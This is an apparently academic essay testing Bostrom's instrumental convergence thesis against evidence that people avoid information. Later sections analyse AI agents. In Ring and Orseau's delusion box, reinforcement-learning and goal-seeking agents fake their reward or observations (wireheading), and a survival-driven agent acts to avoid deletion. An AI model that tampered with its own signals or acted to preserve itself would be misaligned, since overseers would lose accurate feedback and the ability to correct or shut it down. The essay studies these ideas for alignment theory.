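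People's choices alone can't contradict the usefulness claim. A woman who refuses a test may still agree that the result would help her look after her health. A case counts against the claim only if the knowledge would have set back the agent's goals. The Copenhagen bargaining experiment is such a case, because players did worse by looking at the other side's demand than by openly refusing to look. But it covers only one goal in one situation, and the claim is about most goals.

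In stating his thesis, Bostrom treats the usefulness of certain things as "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to this inference. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also thinks there may be reason to separate the claim that something is useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it.

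Gallow's example depends on what someone must give up to get rich. Information avoidance challenges the same step differently, because some people refuse useful information even when they would give up nothing to get it.

### Ignorance as a means to peace of mind

One way to reconcile Bostrom's thesis with avoidance is to treat avoidance as rational and count it among his exceptions. The patient in the medical example values peace of mind for its own sake, so refusing the test can be her best choice. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and she shows all three when she declines.

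His exceptions don't fit the patient as well as they seem to. The closest is the reader who wants a detective story to surprise him, since not knowing the ending is part of what he wants. The patient only wants not to suffer, and would gladly learn her result if a pill removed her dread.

This makes her a harder case for the thesis than the reader is. Few agents want to be surprised by a particular book, but any agent that can be distressed by its beliefs, and dislikes distress, has a reason to avoid some facts whatever else it wants. Ignorance of certain facts could be a convergent instrumental goal among such agents.

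Critics can also reply that a thesis with this many exceptions predicts very little, because one of them will fit almost any refusal of information after the fact. The information may have taken too much money or effort to get, or the person may have had an expert to rely on, a feeling to protect, a commitment to keep or an audience to impress.

A defender of the claim can answer that each exception implies its own predictions. If people refuse information to strengthen their bargaining position, they should do so mainly when the other side will find out, as they did in Copenhagen. If they refuse it out of anxiety, they should still take precautions that reveal nothing about their health.

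But these predictions require some knowledge of what the agent wants. Bostrom presents instrumental convergence as a way to infer an agent's objectives "even without detailed knowledge of an agent's final goals". To predict whether an agent will seek knowledge, however, one first has to find out whether it cares how its own beliefs feel. This weakens the thesis but still leaves it useful for prediction, because it requires only that one fact about the agent, not a full list of its goals.

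### Are people wrong about how bad knowing would feel?

Another defence of the thesis is that people who avoid information are making a mistake. Psychologists who study affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, have often found that people expect bad events to hurt more, or for longer, than they do. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) found that assistant professors expected being refused tenure, a permanent academic post, to make them much less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure within the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it.

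In the medical example, suppose a patient expects D, her distress if she were certain of being ill, to be 60, when it would really be 30. She declines the test, although taking it would have left her better off. Her refusal is therefore no evidence that ignorance serves her goals. It also keeps her from discovering her mistake, because she never finds out how she would have felt.

A study of colostomies suggests one reason why certainty may be easier to live with than people expect. A colostomy diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, so waste collects in a bag. Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients after the operation and found that those with permanent colostomies became happier than those with reversible ones, although their medical prospects were worse. The researchers proposed that people adapt to circumstances they believe are permanent, while hope of returning to normal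 stops them from adapting. The same explanation fits the Canadians who received bad news about Huntington's disease and, after a year, felt better than people who were still uncertain.

The colostomy study isn't direct evidence about avoiding information, because both groups of patients knew their situation. The researchers also didn't decide at random whose colostomy would be permanent, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A patient waiting for a second operation is reminded of her condition every day, whereas many people at risk of Huntington's live as if they were healthy. Someone who hears bad news might adapt and return to her old level of happiness, but if she never hears it, her happiness may not fall in the first place.

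Researchers also disagree about how large forecasting errors are. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that some of the apparent error comes from the questions. People predict how they will feel when they are thinking about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Someone can accurately predict how much a diagnosis will upset her when she thinks of it and still be in a good mood on an ordinary afternoon.

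Even if the errors are large, they don't explain every case. The bargainers in Copenhagen had no feelings about the demand that they could have misjudged, and the smoker with present bias is better off not knowing even though she predicts her own behaviour perfectly. Mistaken forecasts also don't defend the universal claim or the majority claim, because both are about what agents do. They support only the usefulness claim, by suggesting that some people who avoid information would have benefited from it.

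### Knowing what to avoid

A more modest defence is that people avoid only particular pieces of information, and need other knowledge to do so. On Golman and colleagues' definition, someone can avoid information only if she knows it is available. To avoid a Huntington's test out of fear, a woman has to know that the disease runs in her family, that a test exists and roughly what a bad result would mean. Someone who avoided information in general wouldn't have learnt enough to know which facts to avoid.

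Much of the avoidance in experiments also decreases when people have a financial reason to learn the information, as the vouchers in Malawi and the dictator games showed. There is less evidence that avoidance disappears when a disease becomes treatable, and the people who paid to avoid a herpes result show that some avoidance persists even when it costs money.

The best reply is that avoiding only a few facts can matter a great deal. A woman may read widely and learn two languages but choose not to find out whether she carries a gene for a fatal disease, which would affect her plans more than anything else she could learn. Golman and colleagues observe that the people who could benefit most from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it. Counting all facts equally therefore makes the majority claim look safer than weighting them by importance would.

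People who avoid a fact can also come to avoid everything that might reveal it. Golman and colleagues describe prosperous people who stay away from poor neighbourhoods, where they might feel guilty or obliged to give. They also note that when people follow only news outlets that agree with them, those outlets have less reason to report anything else, which affects what other readers learn.

This defence still fits the evidence better than either of the other two does alone. It allows for both rational and mistaken avoidance, and it explains how people can refuse particular facts while working hard to learn others. But it protects the majority claim only if important facts don't count for much more than trivial ones.

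### Does intelligence make people avoid less?

Bostrom expects his thesis to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. But some of those may be reasons to stay ignorant, so it isn't obvious that intelligence makes avoidance rarer.

If avoidance is rational, more intelligent people should be better at judging when it pays. They might also find more uses for the same fact. In the medical example, the test is worth 8 before counting distress, and the patient refuses it when D is above 50. If she found more uses that raised its value to 12, she would refuse only when D was above 75. But a more perceptive person might notice sooner that a seemingly harmless question could lead to bad news.

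If people avoid information because they mispredict how it will make them feel, avoidance should become rarer with intelligence, provided that intelligent people predict their feelings better. If people avoid only the few facts they dread, intelligent people should know more about most things but might be just as reluctant to learn those facts.

Most of the evidence on ability concerns motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that supports what one wants to believe. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Babcock and others (1995), in which people read the materials of a legal case and were paid for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. They then tried to negotiate a settlement. Those who learned their side before reading the materials made more biased predictions and failed to settle more often, which cost them money. They had read everything, so the bias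 came from how they used the information.

A 2017 experiment by Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerical ability makes this worse. Participants saw a small table of results and had to decide what it showed. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate people were also the most politically divided. One explanation was that they checked the figures carefully only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

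Attempts to replicate this finding have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Stanovich, West and Toplak had earlier found that the tendency to favour one's own side is only weakly related to intelligence.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves. It also gives little reason to think that intelligence protects people from bias, which weakens the view that avoidance is a mistake better reasoners would stop making. But people can interpret evidence unfairly without refusing to look at it, so these studies are only indirect evidence about avoidance. Differences in ability between people are also a poor guide to how agents that reason far better than any person would behave.

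### Goals about the world and goals about signals

People's avoidance of information often depends on feelings that an artificial agent may not have. It is more useful to ask whether such an agent's goals are about the world or about its own signals and estimates.

Suppose one machine's goal is for 32 paperclips to exist, and another's is for its paperclip counter to read 32. The first machine has a reason to keep its counter accurate, because it can predict when comparing plans that jamming the counter at 32 would make no paperclips. Jamming the counter would fully achieve the second machine's goal, so that machine has no reason to check whether the paperclips exist.

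Bostrom argues that a machine of the first kind might never stop seeking information, even though its goal is very limited. After making 32 paperclips, it could test whether it had counted correctly, then test again to be surer. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would continue if it had nothing better to do and testing had no downside.

The patient in the medical example has both kinds of goal. She wants to be healthy, which is a goal about the world, and she wants to avoid the distress of believing she is ill. The test helps with the first goal but interferes with the second. A machine with a goal only about the world would have no dread like hers, but it could still refuse information because getting it would use too many resources or because of how someone else would react.

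### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied what agents would do if they could replace their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box at first passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to alter them. The table shows their conclusions about four kinds of agent.

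| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

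The reinforcement-learning agent compares a certain reward of 1 with whatever it could earn honestly. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box by the time P exceeds

1/(2 − r)

For an agent that expects to earn 0.5 honestly, this is two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence. Its formula halves the value of success for every step of delay, so if it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly and three to fake it, it will use the box once P is above 1/128.

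Only two of these agents, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking ones, give up information about the world. They replace what they would have seen, which Ring and Orseau describe as blinding themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only the reward and can leave its other observations alone. It is more like a patient who reads her test result and takes a drug that makes her happy anyway than one who refuses the test.

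The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can't learn anything from a sequence it wrote itself. This does little to support Bostrom's thesis, which is about knowledge as a means, since Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, had designed this kind of agent to explore its world as its final goal.

### What the result assumes

The agents in these arguments are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run it exactly. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

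They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident the box exists. Like a person who avoids information, the agent has to learn something before it can find a way to stop learning.

The most important assumption is that the agents value their observations. A machine whose goal was to make real paperclips wouldn't achieve it by showing itself false ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a reply to Ring and Orseau, proposes that designers define an agent's goals over the model of the environment that the agent infers from its observations. The reply also notes that the knowledge-seeking agent's goal is very specialised, so it offers little help to designers who want an agent to do something else.

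*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the two kinds of goal in another way. "Wireheading" here means tampering with one's own evidence or reward. The paper distinguishes an inner reward from the reward the agent observes, and both from a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. In the most extreme case of tampering, the agent observes the same reward whatever the inner reward is, so the observed reward gives it no information about the true utility function. An agent that used rewards as evidence about what is valuable would lose that evidence by tampering.

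It is also possible for an agent's objective to depend on its own estimates without the agent gaining from self-deception. Gershman lists resistance to self-deception among the design criteria for his agent, which seeks results that are better than it expects. If the agent made every situation seem rewarding, it would expect so much that no result could exceed its expectations.

Finally, Ring and Orseau's agents at first lose nothing by using the delusion box, because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change or delete an agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with the box now behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it survives. To survive, it needs to know about threats, so knowledge is again useful to it as a means.

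The survival agent doesn't seek all knowledge. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it tries a certain action. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it is in such an environment, it will never try the action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. It avoids the action because trying it risks deletion, not because it dislikes what it would learn.

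### Agents with randomly chosen goals

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose goals are unknown to us. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks which acts they would make rational. He proves that, for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, which Bostrom takes to include information. He adds that enhancing her own mind may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what she will choose afterwards.

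Gallow does find some other biases. For example, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. These biases can favour knowledge. Suppose a pen and a spoon are in two closed boxes, and Sia may keep one box. She can look inside both first for free. If she cares only about what she ends up with, looking is better for her whichever object she prefers.

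Gallow's method also allows Sia to care about whether she looked. There are then four possible results, because she can get either object with or without looking. If the value of each result is an independent random draw from the same bell curve, she looks about 70 per cent of the time. This is consistent with his proof. The plans "look and take the pen" and "look and take the spoon" are each as likely to be worse than "don't look" as they are to be better, but she looks if at least one of them is better. With ten boxes and ten different objects, she would look more than 99 per cent of the time.

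These figures assume that looking is free and that Sia can use what she sees. They also assume that a spoon obtained by looking is no more similar to a spoon obtained blindly than to a pen. Most agents that wanted a spoon would want it either way, which would bring the figures closer to 100 per cent. Gallow's results therefore do little to weaken the usefulness claim for free information.

They count more strongly against claims about what Sia will pursue. In another of Gallow's examples, her only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and improving her mind would only delay it. Gallow answers the possible objection that a superintelligence could learn at too little cost for the delay to matter. He says a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so the objection assumes something about her desires.

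Sharadin's criticism also concerns what an agent gives up. He concludes that those who explain promotion by probability should say that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. It isn't enough to say that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose a job applicant will be hired only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

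He applies this to acquiring physical resources and says the argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour. For knowledge, this means that studying the route may help the agent deliver the milk compared with standing still, but not compared with setting off. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Good's theorem, which already specifies the comparison between looking before acting and acting without looking, with everything else equal. Once looking takes time, the theorem no longer determines whether the agent should look.

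### A paperclip maximiser that pays not to know

Another of Gallow's examples shows that an agent can give up something it values to stay ignorant, even if it has no feelings and cares only about the outside world. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a predictor who is never wrong analysed her program and predicted whether she would hand over 1 paperclip at the second of two stages. If the predictor expected her to hand it over, she has already received 100 paperclips. At the first stage, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Otherwise, she hears it.

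In Gallow's version, Sia chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she doesn't know the prediction, she hands over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that she has received the 100. If she does know it, she would learn nothing new by handing over the paperclip and would have one fewer. The table shows how many paperclips she ends up with, assuming the prediction is always right.

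| First stage | Second stage | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 90 and stays ignorant | Pays 1 | 9 |
| Pays nothing and hears the prediction | Pays nothing | 0 |
| Pays nothing and hears the prediction | Pays 1 anyway | 99 |

The last row would be best, but at the first stage Sia foresees that she won't pay once she knows the prediction. She can therefore end with either 9 paperclips or 0, so she pays 90 to stay ignorant. If she could bind herself to a plan, or were the kind of agent that sticks to one, she would hear the prediction, pay 1 and keep 99.

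Gallow uses the example to explain two theories of planning, not to argue that real machines will avoid information. The example requires a perfect predictor and an agent that can't commit itself, but these are extreme forms of conditions in the human cases. Sia can't rely on her later self to follow her plan, like the smoker, and her reward depends on how someone else expects her to act, like the bargainer's. The ability to commit herself would change her decision, but greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily do so, because she isn't making a mistake about the facts.
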